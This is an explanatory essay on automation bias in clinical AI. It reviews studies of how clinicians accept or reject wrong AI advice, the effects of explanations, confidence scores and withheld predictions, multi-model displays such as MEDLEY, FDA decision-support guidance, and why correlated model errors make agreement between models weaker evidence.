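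The published counts imply that when a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor accepted the correction about 85% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer only about 70% of the time. The doctors lost few correct answers mainly because the AI was wrong on only five images, so the ratio of 384 to 13 doesn't mean that they were good at spotting its mistakes. With a less accurate AI, the same doctors would have lost many more correct answers.

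In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, which tested a weaker language model, clinicians made 110 corrections and 23 new errors after seeing its advice, a ratio of nearly five to one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a much stronger model. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with its help, and 477 of these corrected a diagnosis that had been wrong without it. The model was wrong in only 120 of the readings, so accepting every prediction could have introduced at most 120 errors.

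In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change is 13.4*p* − 4.8(1 − *p*), so as a rough estimate, the feedback improves accuracy overall when *p* exceeds about 26%. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from incorrect advice, so their break-even point is about 42%.

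Most tools on sale should easily meet that threshold. But the calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that people react to errors in the same way however rare they are. People might become less watchful with a tool that almost never fails. An average gain also doesn't help the patient whose doctor dropped a correct diagnosis, so there is reason to look for ways to reduce these losses even when the AI helps overall.

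### Experience protects clinicians, but only partly

The table shows the results of the mammography experiment by reader experience, next to the results of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. In the aneurysm study, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had mistaken a harmless variation in the arteries for an aneurysm.

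| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Harmless brain scans rated as clear, no AI | Harmless brain scans rated as clear, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

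The false alarms did not sway the very experienced readers of brain scans, although each figure for the scans comes from only 30 readings. Very experienced mammogram readers did much worse. The type of advice may explain the difference. A false alarm points to a particular spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image, and even experts can find it hard to choose between neighbouring categories.

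Experts who resist an AI more don't necessarily judge it better. In the eardrum study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were the most accurate group without AI, at 78.7%, but with it they reached only 89.7%, while the senior residents rose from 65.0% to 93.8%. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for junior residents. They had better grounds for disagreeing but still overruled the AI too often. The study included only three professors, so one who often rejected the AI could account for much of this.

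*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT-led study of skin disease that compared primary care doctors with people who had no medical training. The lay participants judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had the harder task of listing the conditions that could explain a skin problem. AI improved the accuracy of both groups. The lay participants improved largely by deferring to the AI, and its wrong answers hurt them more than its right answers helped. Those who deferred most did worst without AI. The doctors were much better at catching its errors.

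The groups had different tasks, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. A plausible explanation from Orson Xu, the lead author, is that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the AI to form an opinion. This would also explain why the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues behaved so much like the general public. Their training didn't cover the invented disease, so they had no diagnosis of their own to check the AI against. People in the MIT study also deferred more when they saw an explanation before trying the case themselves.

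If Xu is right, knowledge of the case at hand protects a doctor, and a specialist outside her own field may be nearly as likely as a student to be misled by a wrong AI. That is awkward for hospitals because doctors most want a second opinion on the cases they know least about.

Training also seems to affect how much a wrong AI misleads hospital staff. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support tools before and by 12 among those who hadn't. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory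 because the groups were too small for a proper test.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

In an earlier experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad AI advice by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. The 457 hospital clinicians who took part judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image explanations, which showed what the model's predictions were based on.

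Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps the clinicians didn't look closely, or perhaps they assumed that the model had found a pattern they didn't know about. Someone who has heard that AI can detect things doctors miss may not take an odd-looking heatmap as a warning.

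Image explanations also add little when the AI is working normally. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

Written reasoning has done better in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Only the step-by-step reasoning significantly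 improved accuracy, by 12.2 points over working alone. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the list added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning gave the same diagnosis as the model in over 90% of cases when it was right and about 30% when it was wrong. With the bare diagnosis, the figures were 81–90% and 25–31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. The reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice. These rates include cases where a radiologist would have reached the same answer alone.

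There are two reasons for caution about this result. The first is that GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and on 75% when it wasn't, so some radiologists got better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage for the reasoning, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. The stronger reason is that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it didn't. Some of them no doubt knew the answer anyway, but if radiologists had been checking the reasoning closely, the errors should have led more of them to disagree.

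In the MIT study, by contrast, clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation, and language-model explanations helped them least. This is possibly because the radiologists could check the reasoning against a written history and a scan, while a doctor reading a paragraph about a photograph of a rash has little to check beyond what she can already see. But no experiment has directly varied how much of an explanation clinicians can check.

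### Why a plausible explanation can make bad advice more convincing

Suppose a patient has a cough, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the right diagnosis is heart failure. A language model that wrongly answers pneumonia can cite the cough and breathlessness as evidence. A doctor who checks will find that the patient has both symptoms and that both fit pneumonia. To catch the error, she needs to notice that the explanation leaves out the swollen ankles. Most plausible wrong diagnoses fit some of the facts, so a fluent writer can make a reasonable case for them.

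An explanation is evidence that advice is right only if right advice is more likely than wrong advice to come with a convincing explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds that the advice is right after reading = odds before reading × (A ÷ B)

Here A is the chance that the explanation is convincing when the advice is right, and B is the chance that it is convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should raise the doctor's confidence only from 80% to about 81%. If she assumes that a convincing explanation is three times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, she will be 92% confident. She will then accept more of the model's advice, both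 good and bad, without being any better at telling them apart.

Citations are better evidence than that, but they can also make wrong answers look supported. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the sources behind each of 192 answers from their language model. Their percentages imply that most raters saw support in at least one source for about 85% of the model's right answers and about 46% of its wrong ones. The model was right 92.9% of the time when its answer appeared supported and 65.8% of the time when it didn't, so apparent support was a sound reason for more confidence. But the physicians often gave up correct answers of their own when a wrong answer appeared supported.

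An explanation helps most when it is visibly worse for a wrong answer than for a right one. A measurement that the doctor can repeat, or a quotation that she can check against its source, might expose an error in this way. A longer or more polished paragraph probably won't, because a language model can easily write polished prose whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Confidence scores

A simpler remedy is to tell clinicians how likely the AI is to be right. This helps only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong and clinicians act on the difference. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the chest X-ray classifiers' confidence was only modestly lower when they were wrong.

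Showing clinicians a score with each prediction isn't enough by itself to keep them from following a wrong AI. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI displayed a score from 0 to 100 for each possible cause of respiratory failure, and clinicians still made worse decisions when the prediction was wrong. The scores estimated how likely the patient was to have each disease, not how reliable the model was, and a model can give a very high score and be mistaken.

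A more explicit warning worked better in a second trial by the group that ran the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations.

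This is encouraging, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The errors may also have been easy to catch, because the researchers planted them and other language models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake because a case is misleading, other models may make the same mistake, and the light might stay green.

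In the MIT study, a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation worked best for clinicians. Zewe's account doesn't include a version without the confidence level, so the good result may be due more to leaving out the explanation than to showing the confidence level.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians follow wrong predictions even when they see a score, a developer could have the AI withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Developers have mostly tested this approach, called selective prediction, in simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no prediction will decide exactly as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2025 experiment.

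Each clinician treated nine patients based on real cases. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, and 134 saw a version that replaced doubtful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

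The table shows what happened for the conditions where the AI's prediction was doubtful, which nearly always meant wrong.

| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

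Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the message left 42% of the conditions untreated, about as many as those who saw the wrong prediction and significantly more than the 31% they missed with no AI. Diagnoses showed a similar pattern. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments probably isn't.

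Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite what they had confirmed. They may also have given more weight to conditions with a visible prediction. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and gives no prediction for pneumonia, heart failure already explains the breathlessness, and the clinician has less reason to keep looking. The remaining errors could be the more dangerous kind, since in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

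The experiment also tested selective prediction under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A system in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones.

Practice might reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used decision support tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with the message than with no AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so the difference may have little to do with their experience of AI. The wording could matter as well. A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" knows that she must decide without the model's help, but not whether it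 found two answers about equally likely or lacked useful information, and those situations call for different next steps.

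## Why might several outputs make a system more of an advisor?

A multiple-output display shows a clinician more than one machine answer to the same case. If it showed heart failure and pneumonia as almost equally likely, she would know which two conditions she had to distinguish and could order a test to do so. A message that the model defers to her would not tell her this. The display is therefore more like a good advisor, who mentions what else the problem might be, than an oracle, who gives only a verdict. Developers can produce several outputs in quite different ways, and the clinician learns something different from each.

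### Five ways to produce several outputs

The simplest way to show several outputs is a ranked differential diagnosis, in which one model lists the conditions that could explain, for example, a patient's cough, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The list shows which diagnosis came second and, if it includes probabilities, how close it was to the first. Heart failure at 50% and pneumonia at 45% calls for more checking than 90% and 5%. But every item comes from the same model, so a disease covered poorly in its training may not appear on the list at all.

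Developers can also run one model several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If heart failure comes first in six runs out of ten and pneumonia in four, the clinician learns that the top answer is unstable, which a single run would not show. Ten identical answers should not fully reassure her, because the model may make the same mistake in every run. An ordinary X-ray classifier normally gives the same image the same score every time, so rerunning it adds no information.

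Showing the outputs of separate models side by side can expose a gap in one model's training if the other models don't share it. Of the five arrangements, only this one brings in knowledge from outside a single system.

A system that takes an X-ray and the doctor's notes can give a separate reading of each. If the image suggests pneumonia and the notes suggest heart failure, the clinician knows which evidence to look at again. The readings can differ without either being a mistake, because the notes may include something an X-ray can't show, such as that the patient stopped taking her heart tablets last week.

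Finally, a developer can have several software agents, each playing a different specialist, discuss the case before answering. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) describes a Microsoft system of this kind called MAI-DxO. It reached up to 85.5% accuracy on simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for generalist physicians. All its agents run on the same language model, and the system turns their discussion into one recommendation. Unless the developer also shows the discussion, the clinician doesn't learn whether the agents disagreed.

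### What a merged answer hides

Developers who have several models usually merge their outputs by voting or averaging, because this often makes the final answer more accurate. The result, an ensemble answer, looks just like a single model's answer.

Suppose five models estimate the chance of pneumonia in two patients. For the first patient, all five estimates are 60%. For the second, three are 95% and two are 7.5%. The average is 60% for both, so a display of only the average would look the same. The estimates for the first patient all indicate weak evidence. Something about the second patient leads the models to opposite conclusions, and a clinician who knew this might look for it. A majority vote would also hide the split, because the result would be pneumonia for both patients, by five votes to none for the first and three to two for the second.

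A merged answer could include a score for how much the models disagree. That would warn the clinician about the second patient, but it wouldn't show her what the two dissenting models predicted instead. Abtahi and colleagues give an example from radiotherapy, where several models may draw different outlines around the same tumour. A merged outline can hide the fact that some of the originals included healthy tissue that the radiation should spare. An oncologist would want to know where the outlines differ, and an overall disagreement score would give her little help with that.

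Still, if merging the outputs gives the right diagnosis more often than a clinician would after seeing them all, patients do better when she sees only the merged answer. Showing her the separate outputs helps only if she can do something useful with their disagreement.

### How MEDLEY works

MEDLEY is a design for keeping the outputs separate, which Abtahi and colleagues developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. It works in four steps:

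1. Several models receive the same information about a patient and work in parallel, without exchanging answers. Ideally they come from different teams and learned from different patients.
2. Software compares the outputs and attaches a note on each model's origin, such as the population it learned from and its known weaknesses.
3. The software sorts the diagnoses by how many models named them. A diagnosis is "primary" if at least 30% of models named it, "alternative" if 10–29% did and "minority" if fewer than 10% did.
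4. The clinician sees the consensus together with the diagnoses that had less support, each with its note.

The demonstrator's website, Karolinska Institutet's *MEDLEY*, lists 31 models from eight organisations. With that many models, a diagnosis is primary if at least ten support it, an alternative if four to nine do, and a minority diagnosis if one to three do. More than one diagnosis can be primary.

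Abtahi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin who has chest pain, fatigue and a fever that comes and goes. Four language models each give a different diagnosis: viral myocarditis (an infection that inflames the heart muscle), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), anxiety disorder and Familial Mediterranean Fever. The last is an inherited disease that causes repeated bouts of fever and inflammation, mostly in people of eastern Mediterranean descent. MEDLEY reports inflammation of the heart as the common theme but keeps the suggestion of Familial Mediterranean Fever, with a note that it came from a regional model. The doctor can then add a genetic test to the usual heart tests. In their comparison, a single model answers "viral myocarditis" with 78% confidence, and the doctor misses the inherited disease.

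The demonstrator also included a case of Familial Mediterranean Fever, which supports the design less strongly. In this case, 63% of the models named the disease, so a simple majority vote would have found it too. European models mentioned it least, at 2.0 mentions per model compared with 5.6 for American ones, although Europe includes much of the Mediterranean coast. Abtahi and colleagues had little information about the models' training data, so they inferred the models' characteristics from facts such as release date, size and country. A doctor who used the notes on origin to give a European model extra weight on a Mediterranean disease would have been misled.

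Across the demonstrator's 12 cases, the share of models that backed the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. Abtahi and colleagues see disagreement as a useful sign of diagnostic uncertainty and report that cases with less agreement produced longer lists of alternatives. That pattern depends heavily on two cases, which had 58 and 29 alternatives. The other ten had three or four each, including the case with the least agreement.

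Each case is named after a disease, but in six of the 12 the leading diagnosis was a different condition. In the case named after Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, 90% of models agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of these diagnoses could be complications of the named disease, since sarcoidosis can cause heart failure, and others may be errors in the published table. But if the names are the intended answers, the leading diagnosis did not match the intended answer in any of the five cases with the most agreement. Abtahi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether these diagnoses were correct.

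Another weakness is that a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default) combined the outputs into the final report. Combining them requires judging, for instance, whether "viral myocarditis" and "inflammatory heart disease" count as the same diagnosis, and that judgment can move a diagnosis from one tier to another. The clinician therefore sees the disagreement among 30 black-box models through a report that a black-box model also wrote, either one of the 30 or a separate one.

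All the cases were synthetic, and the test did not measure clinicians' behaviour. The demonstrator shows that software can collect and sort the answers within minutes, but not that doctors make better decisions when they see them. Abtahi and colleagues' 2026 journal version still describes MEDLEY as "not yet a validated clinical tool". In Karolinska Institutet's March 2026 interview, *A new paradigm for medical AI*, Abtahi said that researchers still needed to compare doctors using MEDLEY with doctors using a single model and doctors working alone.

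### The argument for showing alternatives

The case for MEDLEY and similar displays rests on four claims. Seeing alternatives prompts clinicians to compare them, comparing prompts them to check the patient's findings, checking improves their decisions, and the clinician stays in charge throughout. Abtahi and colleagues write that a single-model system promotes automation bias while MEDLEY promotes active reasoning, but they did not test this prediction. Each claim is plausible, but each faces a serious objection.

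Clinicians need time to compare alternatives. Khumalo and Alaqra heard about some staff who already clicked through a single AI's results because checking took longer. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that too many outputs may also exceed what a person can hold in mind at once. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that their solution is to show only the consensus and a summary of the uncertainty by default. Clinicians can open the alternatives if they want, and routine cases with high agreement get a simpler display.

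Showing the individual outputs only after a click is a sensible way to save time, but it considerably weakens the argument that MEDLEY acts as an advisor. A clinician who doesn't click sees a single answer with a confidence signal. She is also least likely to click when nearly all the models agree, so the display offers little protection when they share a mistake.

The second claim is that comparing outputs leads doctors to check them. A list of possible diagnoses can turn a vague doubt into a specific question. For example, heart failure and pneumonia can both cause breathlessness, but a blood test for a hormone that a strained heart releases can help to separate them. A doctor who sees both diagnoses listed has a reason to order that test. Abtahi and colleagues compare the process to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields discuss a cancer patient's care, and they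 cite evidence that such meetings improve staging and treatment planning. The comparison is a bit generous, because specialists at a meeting can question each other and have often met the patient. MEDLEY's models never respond to one another, so the doctor has to weigh their outputs against each other herself.

A doctor shown several outputs might pick the one that matches what she already thought. Suppose she misdiagnoses 20 cases, and an AI that gives one answer is right in 15 of them. Its answer contradicts hers in all 15, giving her a chance to catch each error. Now suppose the AI lists five diagnoses, and her mistaken one is on the list in 10 of those 15 cases. The list contradicts her outright in only five. In the other ten she can find support for her mistake, though she may notice that the AI ranked it low. But the list may also include the right diagnosis in some of the five cases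 where the AI's first choice was wrong. Whether the list helps her more than a single answer depends on how she reads it.

A clinician might also count outputs instead of examining the patient. A count of ten models in favour and three against looks like evidence, and it is quicker to get than going back to the bedside.

Clutter is a problem for the claim that checking improves decisions. MEDLEY treats even hallucinations (answers a model makes up without any basis) as hypotheses for the clinician to verify. In one of the 12 cases, which involved a kidney disease called IgA nephropathy, this left 58 alternative diagnoses, some implausible. Across all the cases, the models mentioned HIV or AIDS 24 times, although only one patient had relevant risk factors.

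Even a much shorter list could create a lot of work. Suppose a display adds ten minority diagnoses for each of 100 patients, and only five of those 1,000 suggestions are correct, each for a different patient whose doctor would otherwise have missed the diagnosis. If the doctors ordered a test for every suggestion, and each test had a 5% false positive rate, they would get about 50 false alarms and at most five real discoveries.

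A sensible doctor would dismiss most of the suggestions at a glance and follow up only the few that were dangerous, treatable and could be ruled out with a cheap test. But to do this she has to recognise which rare disease deserves attention, and she was shown the minority answers because she might not have thought of that disease. A suggestion is more useful to her if it comes with the finding that would confirm it, such as a family history of fevers, than if it is only a name.

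The last claim is that the clinician keeps her authority, because she can choose among several answers but can only accept or reject a single one. The difference is real, but whoever designs the list still strongly influences what she picks. The top item is an obvious default, and she may not think of a diagnosis that no model named. Several outputs could also increase her legal risk. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something an AI had flagged, and a display that records every minority answer gives a plaintiff many more warnings to cite. The mock trials didn't test that situation, though, and jurors might be more forgiving when only one model in 30 had flagged the problem.

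### What should count as collaborative?

Developers often call such systems collaborative, a description that is hard to dispute because it seldom commits them to anything. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest a way to make a similar term, epistemic humility, more precise. Epistemic humility is the readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. They say software cannot have this virtue because it has no awareness or moral agency, but they argue that people can judge whether its observable behaviour is consistent with humility.

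The same approach works for collaboration. A system counts as collaborative if clinicians who use it behave as people do when they get good advice, and researchers can look for the signs:

- After seeing the outputs, clinicians look for information that would separate the candidates, such as a test result or a detail of the patient's history.
- They accept more correct advice without giving up more of their own correct answers, so relative AI reliance rises and relative self-reliance doesn't fall.
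- When a clinician adds a relevant fact, the outputs change in the right direction. When she adds an irrelevant one, they stay much the same.
- Clinicians can reject every output when all of them are wrong, and can point to something about the patient as their reason.

A study could test all of this by giving clinicians the same cases with one output or several and recording what they look up, what they order and what they finally decide. It would need to include cases where every output is wrong. It would not ask clinicians whether the system feels like a colleague, because stated trust has poorly predicted what people do.

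These signs also rule out a display that always hedges. Starke and colleagues warn that when the evidence is strong, very cautious output can mislead as much as overconfident output. If a patient's X-ray shows an obvious fracture, listing four alternatives makes a clear case look doubtful, so it fails as advice.

### One system that states its own doubts

Showing several outputs is one way to make AI more collaborative. An MIT-led group, which wants AI to act as a coach instead of an oracle, plans to use a single system that reports its confidence and requests missing information, an approach it calls "humble" AI.

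*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with a fictional system called HECTOR. It reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old with wheezing and fluid retention and gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points. The doctor disagrees and asks where the uncertainty comes from. HECTOR highlights a patch in the lower left lung and reports that it was trained mostly on data from younger patients. BODHI, the framework behind the example, adjusts the system's behaviour to the case. A routine case with little at stake needs few prompts. Unusual symptoms should make the system look for more information, and the risk of serious harm should make it more likely to hand the decision to a person.

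MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a system that would first score its own certainty. If its confidence is higher than the evidence supports, it flags the mismatch and either requests the tests or patient history that would resolve it or recommends a specialist.

When MEDLEY's models disagree, the doctor has to work out what would settle the matter, whereas a humble system would propose the next step. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues might also have missed fewer treatments if the message had listed the missing information.

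The humble system's weakness is that it has to detect when it doesn't know enough, and it finds no mismatch when it is confidently wrong. A second model might catch the mistake if it makes different errors. The two designs could therefore work together, with disagreement between models triggering the request for more information.

HECTOR also tells the doctor that it would "love to learn". Starke and colleagues rightly caution against presenting AI as a partner with virtues of its own. A charming admission of doubt could make people like a system more without giving them anything to check. HECTOR's statement that it learned mostly from younger patients is useful because the doctor can compare it with her patient's age.

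*Beyond overconfidence* is a conceptual paper without data, and it offers no stronger evidence than MEDLEY on whether doctors make better decisions. According to MIT News, Celi's team at MIT is building the framework into systems based on records from a Boston hospital and plans to introduce it to clinicians there.

### Lists and single answers in US regulation

The idea that a list leaves more room for judgement than a single answer has also shaped American regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software that meets four criteria is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health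 professional. It must also let the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

In September 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion, on recommendations, as requiring options. Software could meet it with a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, but not with a single specific diagnosis or treatment, or with a risk score. The rule is linked to automation bias, which, according to the guidance in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, is more likely when a user sees one selected answer "rather than a list of options". At a webinar the next month, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the agency's Jessica Paulsen explained that people given a single output are more likely to accept it without considering other information.

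Industry lawyers objected on several grounds. The law firm Sidley argued in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation. This is a reasonable point about the statute, but it is weaker when applied to patients, since one display can still cause more over-reliance than another. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when only one made clinical sense. A developer could then meet the rule by adding alternatives that no doctor would choose, which would give the doctor nothing useful to compare.

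The evidence behind the rule was also thin. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single source, a 2004 paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Abtahi and colleagues cite the same paper when they suggest that several outputs may counteract automation bias. That paper is about time-critical decision support. It may well describe a lasting human tendency, but it does not test diagnostic lists.

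The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Under the revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives one specific output still fails the third criterion. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that this leaves the FDA free to withdraw the concession later. The revision also drops the sentence that compared single outputs with lists. It now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion, where the main worry is that a hurried doctor has no time to review the software's reasons.

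One of the new examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may narrow it to one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA explains that software that makes a definitive diagnosis from an image remains a device because it analyses an image and directs the professional's judgement. An X-ray classifier would stay under regulation even if it showed ten possible diagnoses, because it would still fail the first criterion. The dispute over lists therefore matters mostly for software that works from text and test results, which could include language models. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address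 how AI products could meet the criteria.

A sound reason for the revision is that adding poor alternatives to a clear answer wastes a doctor's time and may confuse her. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also note that it made the changes without seeking public comment.

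Covington adds that the FDA doesn't define how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. For the antibiotic, guidelines might settle the question. For a differential diagnosis, the software may have to estimate for each patient whether the alternatives are improbable enough to leave out. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, it will wrongly leave out the alternatives and show only that diagnosis to a doctor who needs to see others.

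## When is agreement between models evidence that they are right?

A hospital can check an AI that may be confidently wrong by running other models on the same patient's data. If three models all identify pneumonia on an X-ray, a clinician will probably feel surer than if only one did. How much surer she should be depends on how often the models agree when they are wrong.

### What three matching answers are worth

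Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and three models each judge whether a patient has it. Each model is right 90% of the time, both for patients who have pneumonia and for those who don't. Under Bayes' rule, a "yes" from one model multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If the models' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely, each further "yes" multiplies the odds by 9 again. Three "yes" answers raise the odds from even to 729 to 1, and a unanimous answer is right about 99.9% of the time.

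Now suppose all three models get the same 6% of X-rays wrong. On the rest, they err independently about 4.3% of the time, so each is still right on 90% of cases overall. All three are right on 0.94 × 0.957³ of cases, or about 82.5%, and all three are wrong on about 6%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 82.5 ÷ 88.5 of the time, or about 93%. The first "yes" still raises the odds to 9 to 1, but the other two together raise them only to about 14 to 1.

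| | Independent errors | Shared error in 6% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each model right | 90% | 90% |
| All three right | 72.9% | 82.5% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Models split two to one | 27.0% | 11.5% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| Two-to-one majorities that are right | 90.0% | 95.7% |

A hospital that tested each model separately would find the same accuracy whether the models' errors were independent or shared. If it also counted how often the models agreed, the models with shared errors would look better, because they would agree on 88.5% of cases instead of 73%. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital would have to check the answers against known diagnoses and count the cases that all three models got wrong.

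If a misleading X-ray always misleads all three models, a two-to-one majority is more reliable than a unanimous answer, because a split shows that the X-ray is not misleading. In practice, an X-ray might mislead only two of the models, and the majority would then be wrong.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much correlated errors weaken a vote. If the errors of *N* models have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), their vote share varies as much as that of *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent models. In the example, ρ is about 0.57, so the three models count as 1.4. A hundred such models would count as 1.7. Their majority vote could never be right on more than 94% of cases, because extra votes don't help with an X-ray that every model misreads.

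Shared errors reduce the reliability of agreement more when the condition is rare. If only one patient in 100 had pneumonia, a unanimous "yes" from the models would be right about 88% of the time with independent errors and about 12% of the time with shared ones.

### Where shared errors come from

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If that text mostly describes heart attacks as they appear in men, several models may miss the same woman's heart attack.

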